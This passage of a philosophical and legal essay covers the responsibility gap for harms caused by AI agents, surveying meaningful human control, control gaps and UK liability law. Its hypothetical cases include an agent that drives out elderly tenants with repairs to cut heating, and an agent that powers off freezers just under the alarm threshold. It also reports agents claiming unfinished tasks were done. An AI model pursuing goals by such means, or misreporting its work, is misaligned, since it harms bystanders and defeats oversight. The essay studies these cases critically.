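In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt or drastically reduce the use of AI because of the gap and with optimists who hope to bridge it. His argument draws on a distinction between three forms of responsibility. Attributability concerns what someone's conduct reveals about her character or commitments. Someone is accountable when she is a fit target for blame or resentment because of how she treated others. Answerability concerns the reasons she can give for her conduct.

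Tom's injury shows how these can occur separately. Nobody has to resent David or think him callous, but Tom's family can fairly ask him why he chose robots, what he knew about their faults and what he will do now. He can answer these questions even though he could not have stopped the pull. Answering for the injury still requires some control, because the decision had to be his to make, but it does not require control over the injury itself.

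Many people may have to answer for a harm if doing so does not require fault. Tom's family could also question the robot's developer and whoever approved the robot for use with frail people. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener accepts that AI poses a significant challenge but argues that it leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

Someone who believes in the gap can agree with much of this. Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame, and David's willingness to explain himself does not show that anyone deserves blame. His explanation is also incomplete. He can say why he bought the robot, but not why it pulled so hard, because nobody could find out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count such failures of explanation as a separate gap. Tigard's distinction therefore refutes the claim that no one is responsible in any sense, but not the narrower claim that no one deserves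 blame.

### Harms that remain after reasonable care

Sceptics can also concede that sometimes nobody is to blame, but deny that this is unusual. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the example of a bridge. No bridge can survive everything, so somebody has to decide how reliable it should be, considering its cost, its usefulness, what a collapse would do and who would suffer. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. It might specify that the bridge must last 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to +50°C, under vehicles of up to five tons.

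If a driver takes a seven-ton truck across a bridge and the bridge collapses, he is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is responsible, and the inspector probably is too. But if the bridge was sound and collapsed after the kind of heavy rain expected once in 300 years, nobody is at fault for the deaths, because the resources needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

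For some products, a single failure cannot show whether the product is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000. A regulator cannot judge from one hallucinating patient whether the drug meets this standard, and has to know how many others took it and what happened to them. If the drug meets the standard, its maker is not blameworthy. But the maker knowingly sells something that can cause serious harm, so Simpson and Müller still consider it responsible and think it may owe compensation. The company with 10,000 agents is in much the same position.

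Simpson and Müller do call the result a gap, but only in blameworthiness. Unlike Sparrow, they do not think such a gap makes a weapon impermissible. They think the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, which they say requires that it expose civilians to less risk than a human army would and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller also argue that a lower total is not enough to make a risk fair, using numbers from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, which leaves 11. The second policy would save more lives but make a million people five times as likely to die.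 Simpson and Müller reject it, though they would accept a policy that lowered some people's risk and eliminated other people's. A company whose agents make fewer mistakes than its clerks did would therefore still have to check whether some customers, perhaps those with very common names, were now worse off.

The obvious reply is that the aircraft in Sparrow's example selected the soldiers, whereas a flood does not choose its victims. Simpson and Müller apply the bridge model only to machines whose ends the programmers have fixed. If a machine can partly choose its own ends, they hold those who deploy it responsible for its unjust killings. But they support this with cases in which the deployment was plainly wrong, such as a warlord arming children. They do not explain who would be to blame if people had good reason to deploy such a machine and took every precaution.

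The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur, but asks why they should trouble anyone. Champagne (2025) writes in a critical reply, *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, that Königs thinks gaps plausibly arise only when neither carelessness nor malice caused the harm. On this view, a reckless engineer is still blameworthy however autonomous her machine is, so she still has a reason to be careful.

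Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition. A hurricane far out at sea may bother nobody, but a calamity has to bother someone, and he thinks a responsibility gap does too. This objection is mostly about words, because Königs could stop using "gap" and still ask what is so bad about a harm for which nobody deserves blame.

Champagne's other, more substantial objection is that Königs underestimates what autonomy means. He argues that once a truly autonomous robot is at large, its decisions have no causal link to its makers, and it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. Another sceptic, Huzeyfe Demirtas, had compared an AI weapon to an arrow that a soldier shoots with all reasonable care and that kills someone anyway. Champagne replies that an arrow does such harm only by going wrong, whereas an autonomous machine may do harm while working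 exactly as intended. He compares the machine instead to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that may fly wherever they like.

However, the revolver example seems to support the sceptics. A police chief who issued such guns would have a great deal to answer for, wherever the cowboys went. Champagne also admits that training gives a machine tendencies, so that an AI soldier will usually pick the right targets. If so, it matters who trained it. He says that a responsibility gap arises only from autonomy that resembles free will, so a system that merely chooses actions nobody specified would not create one.

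### Older cases of the same kind

If nobody can be blamed for some of the harms caused by AI systems, the same may already have been true of some harms caused by ferries, companies, employees, children and drugs.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had put no lights in the captain's cabin that might have warned him. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the disaster to separate the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap. Several people were responsible for the deaths, and it was hard to work out who was responsible for what, and how much. Many AI accidents will be like this. But an investigation could find the mistakes people had made on the ferry, while even a perfect investigation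 of Porter's care home might find none.

A company can do something that none of its members wanted. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and vote on each question separately. One doubts its safety, another its legality and the third its profits, so every question passes by two votes to one. The company launches a product that each director would have rejected. Philosophers have discussed responsibility gaps in such groups as well as in machines, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept is defective for both and proposes splitting it in two. The company example shows that an act can have no individual author even when no machine is involved. But the directors could read the minutes and change the voting rule, whereas nobody can read a neural network in this way. The company also has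 money to pay damages.

An AI agent resembles an employee whose employer gives her a goal and lets her choose the means. The employer may have to pay for harm she does even if he was not at fault. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) argues for a related idea, that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. But a dishonest employee deserves blame herself, so someone is to blame even when her employer is innocent, whereas most writers on the subject do not think an AI agent can deserve blame.

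Children are closer to AI agents in this respect, since they make decisions for which they cannot bear full blame. Simpson and Müller think there was a real responsibility gap when two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, on the assumption that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. They see no gap when adults arm child soldiers or let a learner drive a car alone. So the gap depends on whether an adult gave the child a dangerous task, and people who deploy AI agents do give them tasks. Parents, however, cannot test a child in thousands of simulated situations or switch him off.

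A new drug may have side effects that nobody has thought of. Its maker knows this, and can test the drug on a few people first and then monitor everyone else who takes it. People can therefore prepare for harms they cannot describe, and a developer releasing a new model is in much the same position. But unlike a drug, an agent pursuing a goal may respond to a safeguard by finding a way around it, and the harm may then look like something the agent was trying to do.

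### A harm of a kind nobody had considered

Imagine a landlord uses an AI agent to manage a large block of flats and tells it to keep energy use down. He and the developer test it for months, making sure it never leaves a flat too cold, overcharges anyone or reveals private information. After that, the landlord reviews a sample of its decisions every week. A year later, a tenant's daughter notices that the agent has been scheduling noisy repairs next to the flats that use the most heating. Four elderly tenants have moved out because of the drilling, and empty flats need hardly any heat. Every repair was due sooner or later, so no single order looked suspicious. But the agent's notes list the four flats and the date each became empty.

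Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap by three conditions: an agent that cannot be morally responsible does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. A human caretaker who drove out old people in this way would certainly deserve blame, so the case is a gap unless the sceptics can find someone who is responsible.

Tracing leads back to the landlord's decision to use the agent, which was reasonable given what he knew. Nobody had measured an error rate for this harm because nobody had looked for it. The comparison with a flooded bridge seems wrong, because the agent apparently singled out these tenants and kept going until they left.

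Most of the disagreement then is about whether anyone could have foreseen that kind of harm, which depends on how broadly the harm is described. Nobody had thought that an agent might drive out tenants with building work, but anyone who uses agents might have expected one to reach its goal by means its owner would never accept. Himmelreich favours a broad description. He thinks a commander can foresee that a weapon may malfunction, whether it mistakes civilians for soldiers or deliberately attacks them. But with a description this broad, hardly anyone could plead ignorance, including the engineer whom the sceptics wanted to excuse, since she knew that bridges can fall.

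They could answer that the landlord chose to let the agent pick its methods, so he had a special duty to monitor them. If a glance at the list of departing tenants would have revealed the pattern, he was careless and is to blame. If he did look, and four departures in a large block were nothing unusual, it is hard to see what he did wrong. He still owes the tenants an explanation, and perhaps an apology and the cost of moving, but he did not intend to get rid of them. The next landlord who hears about the case will have a much weaker excuse, because this kind of harm will be known by then.

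## Proposals to keep or take responsibility

The landlord whose agent drove out four tenants may have done nothing wrong, in which case the tenants have nobody to blame. Some philosophers accept that such cases can happen but think people can design systems so that someone remains responsible, or take responsibility for harms that were nobody's fault.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take this middle position. They reject Matthias's fatalism but think Simpson and Müller underestimate how much AI changes. They also distrust quick fixes, because engineers who try to make AI explainable tend to forget the psychology and politics of the people using it, and lawyers who propose new liability rules rarely say how moral habits should also change. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would instead design the whole system of people, institutions and machines for what they call meaningful human control.

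### Responding to reasons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and several governments demanded such control over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that nobody had a detailed theory of it, so engineers did not know what to build. Putting a person in the loop is not enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack, but he may lack the information to judge it or may misunderstand what the weapon can do.

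Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if it results from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. A woman with severe agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street, know that she ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. Her own mind causes her behaviour, but it does not respond to reasons well enough for her to be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the way its makers and users decide, and derive two conditions for controlling it.

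The **tracking** condition requires the machine's behaviour to change with the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. If a commander wants to spare children, the weapon must detect whether children are at the target and hold its fire if they are. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classical control engineering, which focuses on the controller's causal influence over the machine.

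A good record does not prove that a system meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well because most of the wolves had snow behind them, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The **tracing** condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for it. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors, quotes the original condition as requiring "a proper moral understanding".

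Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In an emergency he has a split second to decide whether to override it, so he must find out before flying whether it will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision he can no longer prevent. If he checked properly but the designers had misunderstood their own system, the responsibility traces back to them. Designers must therefore make it possible for pilots to check.

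Neither condition requires a human to approve every action. The conditions also do not guarantee that the system does good, because a machine can respond faithfully to the reasons of people with bad aims.

### An agent that buys hospital supplies

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent buy gloves, syringes and dressings without human approval. The hospital wants to save money, but not at the expense of patients who are allergic to latex. Before using the agent, the staff offer it cheap latex gloves in a simulation, and it refuses them. When they change the scenario so that only the hospital's garage will use the gloves, it buys them. The head of purchasing knows that the agent relies on a stock database that can be several hours out of date, so she has told it to call her in a major emergency. She also knows she will have to answer for its orders. The hospital meets both conditions, at least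 for this risk, although no human approves the orders.

A second hospital uses the same agent but tells it to consider only price and durability. For a year it too buys latex-free gloves, but only because they are cheaper. Then the price of latex gloves falls, the agent switches to them, and a patient has a severe reaction. Like the program that relied on the snow, the agent had been responding to the wrong thing. A clerk approved the order, along with 400 others that day. She assumed the IT department had checked the agent's instructions, and the IT department assumed she had. This hospital fails both conditions even though a human approved every order.

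Its failure does not excuse everyone, because whoever put the agent into service without deciding who would check its instructions may be to blame. The conditions are mainly useful beforehand, when the hospital can still change the instructions and train the clerk.

They are harder to apply to reasons that nobody has thought of. The landlord tested his agent for months, but not for a danger that had never occurred to him. An agent can also respond well to immediate reasons but miss the larger ones behind them. For example, a self-driving car may brake and merge whenever it should but ignore its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

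### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They think some alleged gaps are accidents for which nobody is to blame. In other cases somebody is to blame indirectly, as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because they started drinking. They argue that the real problem is a control gap, a mismatch between the causal control an agent has over events and the moral control it should have. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A delivery robot that can knock people over, but cannot recognise that it shouldn't, has a control gap even when the pavement is empty.

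Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who direct a machine while it acts, from "enablers" such as designers, software engineers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully autonomous machine has no operator, so nobody is in charge of it at the moment of an accident. But it does have enablers, and they propose that enablers have a duty to close control gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable. The second hospital was therefore already open to criticism during the year in which its agent bought the right gloves.

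They suggest four ways of closing a control gap: making the machine a moral agent, giving humans meaningful control over it, engineering it for safety (for instance by blocking all purchases of latex gloves), or relying on social control, the ways a society makes its members keep to its norms.

The proposal directs attention to people who can still prevent the harm, but it is less convincing as proof that responsibility gaps do not exist. If the landlord took every reasonable precaution, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to call the loss of four tenants an accident, even though it would not have been one if a human caretaker had done the same. Even *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* keeps a refined version of the concept, called "epistemic responsibility gaps", alongside a separate concept of "control misalignments".

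### Taking responsibility without fault

Even well-controlled systems will do some harm, and several philosophers have asked whether people can take responsibility for it. In 2015 Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high standing, such as a senior officer, could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, an arrangement they called a blank cheque. The officer would accept blame and, if necessary, punishment in exchange for the prestige of her position. Her agreement would be enough to make her responsible for a bombing, even if nothing else connected her to it. The agreement has to be voluntary, but an army could make it a condition of the post. If nobody signed, the army would have to leave the weapon unused.

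However, blame normally depends on what someone did. If a mother offered to go to prison for her son's burglary, a court that accepted the offer would be punishing an innocent woman. Sparrow objected that punishing the officer would be unfair. The officer's consent makes it less unfair, but it does not make her guilty. The arrangement might still save lives, because an officer who expects to be punished has a strong reason to reject a weapon she does not trust.

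Kiener criticised this proposal in 2022 and suggested that people take on answerability instead of blame. People can sometimes change what they owe one another just by saying something, as a patient does by consenting to an operation. Kiener argued that people can likewise make themselves answerable for harm done by an AI system, before or after it happens. If the director of the second hospital tells the injured patient that she will answer for the gloves, the patient may demand an explanation from her, but may not blame her merely because she offered one. Having this power does not by itself oblige anyone to use it, so the patient is no better off if everyone at the hospital stays silent.

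Goetze thinks that computing professionals have an obligation to take responsibility for harm their systems cause. He says they are "morally entangled" with the systems they design, and compares their responsibility to vicarious responsibility, which one person has for what another does. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, her parents should apologise and pay for the glass even if they were looking after her properly. On this view, the professionals owe the victims an account and some kind of repair, but they do not deserve blame. It is less clear which professionals have this duty. Thousands of people may have contributed to a model, including a tester who worked on it for a week, and few of them could afford to compensate anyone. The duty is easier to apply to the company that employed them.

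### Half a million tasks a day

All these proposals face the objection that human oversight becomes a formality when agents are fast and numerous. Matthias already argued that supervisors may know too little or be too slow, and *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that people tend to passively accept whatever an automated system proposes.

At the company whose 10,000 agents carry out 500,000 tasks a day, a supervisor who tried to check every task in an eight-hour day would have about 0.06 seconds for each. At a minute per task she could check 480, so the company would need more than 1,000 supervisors to check them all. If one task in 100,000 contained a harmful error, a single supervisor who checked 480 random tasks a day and recognised every such error she saw would find one about every 208 days. Over the same period, the agents would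 harm about 1,040 customers.

Meaningful human control does not require the supervisor to check every task, so the objection does not refute it. But somebody still has to find out whether the agents respond to the right reasons. The supervisor will learn very little about this by watching them work, and more from tests designed around particular reasons, like the one with the latex gloves. Even these tests may not reveal how agents affect one another. If the purchasing agents of 50 hospitals hear of a possible shortage and each doubles its order, together they could empty the warehouse even if each order is sensible. Under Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's duty, a company that cannot reduce such risks to an acceptable level would have to run fewer agents, or none.

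People can take responsibility for agents they do not oversee, so the proposals of Champagne and Tonkens, of Kiener and of Goetze also survive the objection. But with so many agents, taking responsibility may mean very little. An executive who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever harm the agents cause, at 1,825 harms a year, can hardly take each one to heart, and may just be a scapegoat. If she makes herself answerable, she can explain why the company runs the agents, but probably not why one of them paid the wrong person. The number of agents affects repair least, because a company can compensate 1,825 customers without understanding every error.

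### The Accountability Horizon

In a preprint of April 2026, two researchers claim to have proved mathematically that beyond a certain level of autonomy, responsibility can no longer be fully divided among individuals. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, represent each individual's responsibility for an outcome as a share between 0 and 1. They say that any acceptable way of assigning the shares must satisfy four axioms:

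- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the probability of the outcome have a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is greater than the probability with which they could foresee that type of outcome when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is above some minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to matter.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

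The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents influence one another, such as a doctor who acts on a program's advice and whose decisions then change what the program recommends. Each AI agent in the loop has an autonomy score. To calculate it, Tibebu and Shemtaga take the weight of the agent's own policy in its choices, as opposed to a policy its human supervisor would approve, and multiply this by the fraction of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop and n the number of people and AI agents in it. The proof then has four steps:

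1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability nobody else has a share.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By the foreseeability bound, the shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three, the limit is 2/3. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of a trading firm whose smallest loop has three members and a Λ of 0.621. The shares can then add up to as much as 1.137, which is enough. If Λ rises to 0.7, they add up to 0.9 at most, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The firm is invented, and they tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems. They acknowledge that these tests show only that the model is consistent, and that nobody has yet measured the scores in real organisations.

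The theorem does not apply if there is no loop. If officials review an AI system's drafts, and the system does not react to their responses before the decision is made, accountability is possible in the model at any level of autonomy. That would hold even for an official who approves thousands of drafts without reading them, so the theorem does not address nominal oversight.

A defender of human control could accept that people are responsible only for what they helped to cause, although Champagne and Tonkens's officer would be an exception. The foreseeability bound is much harder to accept. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the bound limits his share of responsibility to a sixth. Completeness requires somebody to have the other five sixths, but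 nobody else did anything. The axioms therefore conflict even without a loop or an AI system, and most people would hold the man fully responsible.

The second step of the proof is also doubtful. People can often predict an agent's results without knowing what it believes or what it will do next, as Deep Blue's programmers could. If an outcome is likely anyway, a member of the loop may foresee it with a probability well above 1 − Λ.

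Tibebu and Shemtaga add that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem while the agents' autonomy stays the same. But an agent's autonomy score depends partly on how little its supervisor can infer about its beliefs. A tool that helped the supervisor infer more would therefore make the agent less autonomous by definition, and could bring the system back below the limit.

They also consider weaker axioms. If the shares only have to add up to a number below 1, the limit rises but remains. If it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as some Ubuntu and Confucian traditions might allow, the impossibility disappears. The theorem is therefore about dividing responsibility among individuals, and someone who denies that responsibility must be divided can reject completeness.

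### Overseeing an agent before it acts

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues reject this, arguing that more responsibility for one person does not mean less for the others. If an agent does harm, the person who delegated the task to it and the company that provided it may each be answerable for all of the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness by noting that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But this practice fits better with the view that shares need not add up to 1.

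Baum and colleagues agree that people cannot supervise a busy agent action by action without losing the benefit of having one. Their example is the leader of a research group who lets an agent handle dozens of messages an hour. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students she has committed to supervise. She cannot see the problem from any single refusal, and by the time she notices the pattern, the students have missed their meetings.

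Baum and colleagues therefore want most of the oversight to happen before the agent acts. The group leader writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values and commitments it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the agenda. After the week of refusals, for example, she might add that supervision takes priority over interviews with journalists. People can still intervene while the agent is working, but mainly in the situations the agenda specifies.

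Someone who writes and maintains such an agenda is answerable for harms of the kind her role requires her to prevent, even if she did everything properly. The group leader is answerable because of her role, whereas in Kiener's 2022 proposal people became answerable by choosing to be. The philosopher David Shoemaker had objected that nobody can be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the group leader could have taken precautions earlier against harms of that type. If her agenda was careless, she may also be to blame. If it was sound and the agent failed to follow it, the provider has to answer for that failure.

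This account denies completeness and avoids the foreseeability bound, since the group leader's responsibility is not limited to what she could predict. But it does not show that the theorem is wrong about the systems it describes. Baum and colleagues exclude cases where several agents negotiate with one another, several people share the oversight, or an institution does the delegating. These exclusions rule out the trading firm and the company with 10,000 agents. They also rule out a hospital, unless one employee counts as the person delegating the task.

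The group leader also has to read enough of the agent's records to notice patterns. Baum and colleagues admit that this may become "oversight theatre", in which agendas and inspection reports satisfy a regulator but change nothing. They require that she be able to express her reasons in a form the agent can use, inspect what it did, and change the agenda quickly enough to matter. A million machine-readable justifications that no human can read would not count as inspection. They think present agents probably do not meet these requirements, partly because *Agents of Chaos* found agents reporting tasks as finished when they were not. They conclude that people should wait to use a high-risk agent if overseeing it effectively depends on requirements that nobody can yet meet.

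## The view that existing law can deal with the harm

A court can order a company to pay for a harm without deciding whether anyone there deserves blame, as the Supreme Court of California did after William Greenman's lathe accident. Many lawyers therefore think that the responsibility gap philosophers describe matters less in court. They expect existing rules, especially those of contract and negligence, to make a person or company pay for most AI harms.

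The most detailed recent case for this view is a Legal Statement on liability for unintended harm caused by AI systems, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led group chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge. Six lawyers drafted the statement with help from outside experts. It covers private law in England and Wales, but not data protection, intellectual property or the use of AI by public authorities.

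The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, predicts that judges will find it persuasive. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group, also describes the taskforce's job as promoting the use of English law for new technology. That job gives the taskforce some reason to find English law ready for AI, and very few cases have yet tested whether it is.

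### Autonomy as the legal difficulty

The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, which covers the draft of January 2026, explains that a system is autonomous in this sense if it can generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. Such a system has three features:

- the relationship between its inputs and outputs is unpredictable;
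- the reasoning between them is opaque;
- its user has only limited control over the output.

These are failures of prediction, understanding and control, which can also occur separately. The taskforce groups them because it thinks they cause most of the legal uncertainty about AI.

AI systems are not legal persons in England, so nobody can sue one. The taskforce asks which people and companies should pay, and it expects contracts to settle this in most commercial cases. A developer might promise that its system will reach a certain accuracy. If the system falls short, the developer has broken the contract, even if it was careful. A victim who has no contract with anyone involved will usually have to rely on the law of negligence.

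The taskforce's main conclusion about autonomous systems is that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm the systems cause, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. Matthias, by contrast, expected responsibility to disappear as the machine became more independent.

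### A weekend without an alarm

Suppose a company that manages a business park uses an AI agent to reduce its electricity bill. The agent can switch circuits on and off in every building, and the company has told it not to set off any alarms. One building is a cold store, where a drug company keeps medicines worth $20 million. The freezers sound an alarm after 30 minutes without power. One hot weekend, when electricity is expensive, the agent switches the freezers off for 28 minutes at a time, with short bursts of power in between. No alarm sounds, the freezers warm up, and by Monday the medicines are worthless. The drug company has a contract with the cold store's operator but none with the park's manager.

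To win a negligence claim, the drug company has to show that a defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss of a foreseeable kind.

The park company probably owed a duty, because it controlled the power to other people's freezers. HSF Kramer reports that the taskforce will often regard AI as simply a tool of whoever controls it, so using an agent does not remove a duty the company would have had anyway.

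It is less clear whether the developer of the agent owed a duty. The taskforce discusses a similar question about software that helps radiologists read scans. According to A&O Shearman's summary in *AI liability*, the developer may owe a duty to patients if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. A developer that has sent out updates to deal with risks is more likely to owe a duty. A&O Shearman points out that this could discourage developers from fixing their products, but thinks the risk of being sued for not fixing them will usually outweigh this disincentive.

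If the agent runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company is the least likely of the three to owe a duty. People use such models for so many purposes that it may be hard to show this use was foreseeable. A pending Californian case, *Raine v OpenAI*, may test how far such a duty extends. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the claimants say ChatGPT contributed to Mr Raine's suicide and argue that OpenAI had a duty to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources.

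The drug company's claim is easier to make because its medicines physically spoiled. If the power cut had only delayed a delivery and cost it a sale, the company would have had to show a special relationship in which the defendant had assumed responsibility towards it. Many mistakes that agents make, such as a bad trade or a payment to the wrong person, lose people money without causing physical damage. A stranger who suffers such a loss may have no claim in negligence, even against a careless company.

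### What reasonable care would have cost

The taskforce expects courts deciding breach to consult expert evidence and industry guidance, and to ask whether the defendant should have used AI at all and how it chose and tested the system. If a system's behaviour comes from machine learning, courts may have to examine the training data and the tests instead of the program. Failing to use AI could also be negligent, for example if a radiologist did not use a system that would have detected a patient's cancer.

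American courts sometimes express the idea of reasonable care as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard, Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. English judges weigh much the same factors without the algebra.

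Suppose the park company could have paid electricians $200,000 to find every circuit that feeds a freezer and fit it with a lock the agent cannot operate. If there was a 2% chance that the agent would otherwise spoil the medicines, the expected loss was 2% of $20 million, or $400,000. The locks cost half as much, so leaving them out was negligent. This assumes the locks would have removed the whole risk. If they had removed only a quarter of it, they would have prevented an expected loss of $100,000, which is less than they cost, and the company could reasonably have left them out.

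But this may be the first time anyone has let an agent control the power in a business park, in which case there are no records from which to calculate the 2%. The locks cost $200,000, which is 1% of the $20 million loss, so the park company needed them if the probability was above 1%. Suppose an expert for the drug company puts the probability at 5%, which makes the expected loss $1 million, and an expert for the park company puts it at 0.1%, which makes the expected loss $20,000. Under the formula, the park company needed the locks on the first estimate but not on the second.

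If the judge averages the estimates, the result depends on how likely she thinks each expert is to be right, which the formula does not determine. If she thinks both equally likely to be right, the expected loss is $510,000 and the park company was negligent. If she thinks the company's expert nine times as likely to be right, the expected loss is $118,000 and the company was not negligent.

The company could have tried to measure the risk in simulation. If the 2% refers to a year of operation, the company would have needed about 300 simulated years without an accident to be 95% confident that the true figure was below 1%. Even that result would be weak evidence if the simulation did not include freezers with delayed alarms.

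A court can avoid part of the problem by asking whether the company made a reasonable effort to find out how its system might fail. If a simulation would have cost $30,000 and the company ran none, its ignorance is a poor excuse. The case is much harder if the company tested thoroughly and found nothing. Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would go wrong.

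### Proving that carelessness caused the loss

The drug company must also prove factual causation, which usually means showing that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The agent's opacity may matter little here. If the park company was careless to leave out the locks, the drug company need not explain why the agent switched the freezers off, because the locks would have prevented it from doing so.

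Opacity matters more if the drug company sues the developer for, say, leaving out a standard instruction to protect frozen goods. The court then has to decide whether the agent would have followed that instruction. The taskforce gives two reasons why this may be difficult. The evidence may be missing, perhaps because the developer did not keep records it should have kept. A court can then judge the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically. Or the records may be complete but still not explain the agent's behaviour.

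Experiments can help in both situations. Suppose engineers restore the agent to its state on the Friday evening, add the missing instruction and simulate the weekend 1,000 times. If the medicines spoil in 300 runs, the instruction would probably have saved them, which is enough for a civil claim. If they spoil in 700 runs, the claim fails under the ordinary rule, although the instruction would have given the medicines a 30% chance of surviving the weekend.

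Courts have occasionally relaxed this rule. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had been exposed to asbestos at more than one job, and scientists could not show which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that courts might treat the opacity of AI similarly. However, A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so it may not help the owner of spoiled medicines.

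The final statement adds another exception, for cases where several careless parties contribute to one harm. Suppose five companies carelessly let their agents draw extra power during the same hour, and the supply to the freezers fails. If any four would have been enough to cause the failure, each company can say that the failure would have happened anyway. A court may still hold a company liable if it materially contributed to the damage. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this should not apply to AI.

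### Whether the agent's act breaks the chain

A party whose carelessness helped to cause a loss may still avoid liability if a later event breaks the chain of legal causation. The maker of a knife is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain between making the knife and the injury. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce applies the same reasoning to criminals who misuse AI. Developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for such misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse.

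The park company might argue that the agent decided to switch off the freezers, just as the criminal decided to stab someone. The taskforce prefers to compare an AI system to a child. Children have limited autonomy, but even their deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation.

In its draft, the taskforce considered whether a system that learns new behaviour might break the chain of causation, as an extraordinary natural event sometimes can. It thought judges would be slow to accept this, partly because they would prefer some legal person to be liable for the harm. That view is partly an interpretation of earlier cases and partly a prediction about what judges will want. It is plausible for the business park, where the company gave the agent control of the switches and could have taken it away, but less obviously so for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not have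 known that the cold store existed.

### How broadly to describe the harm

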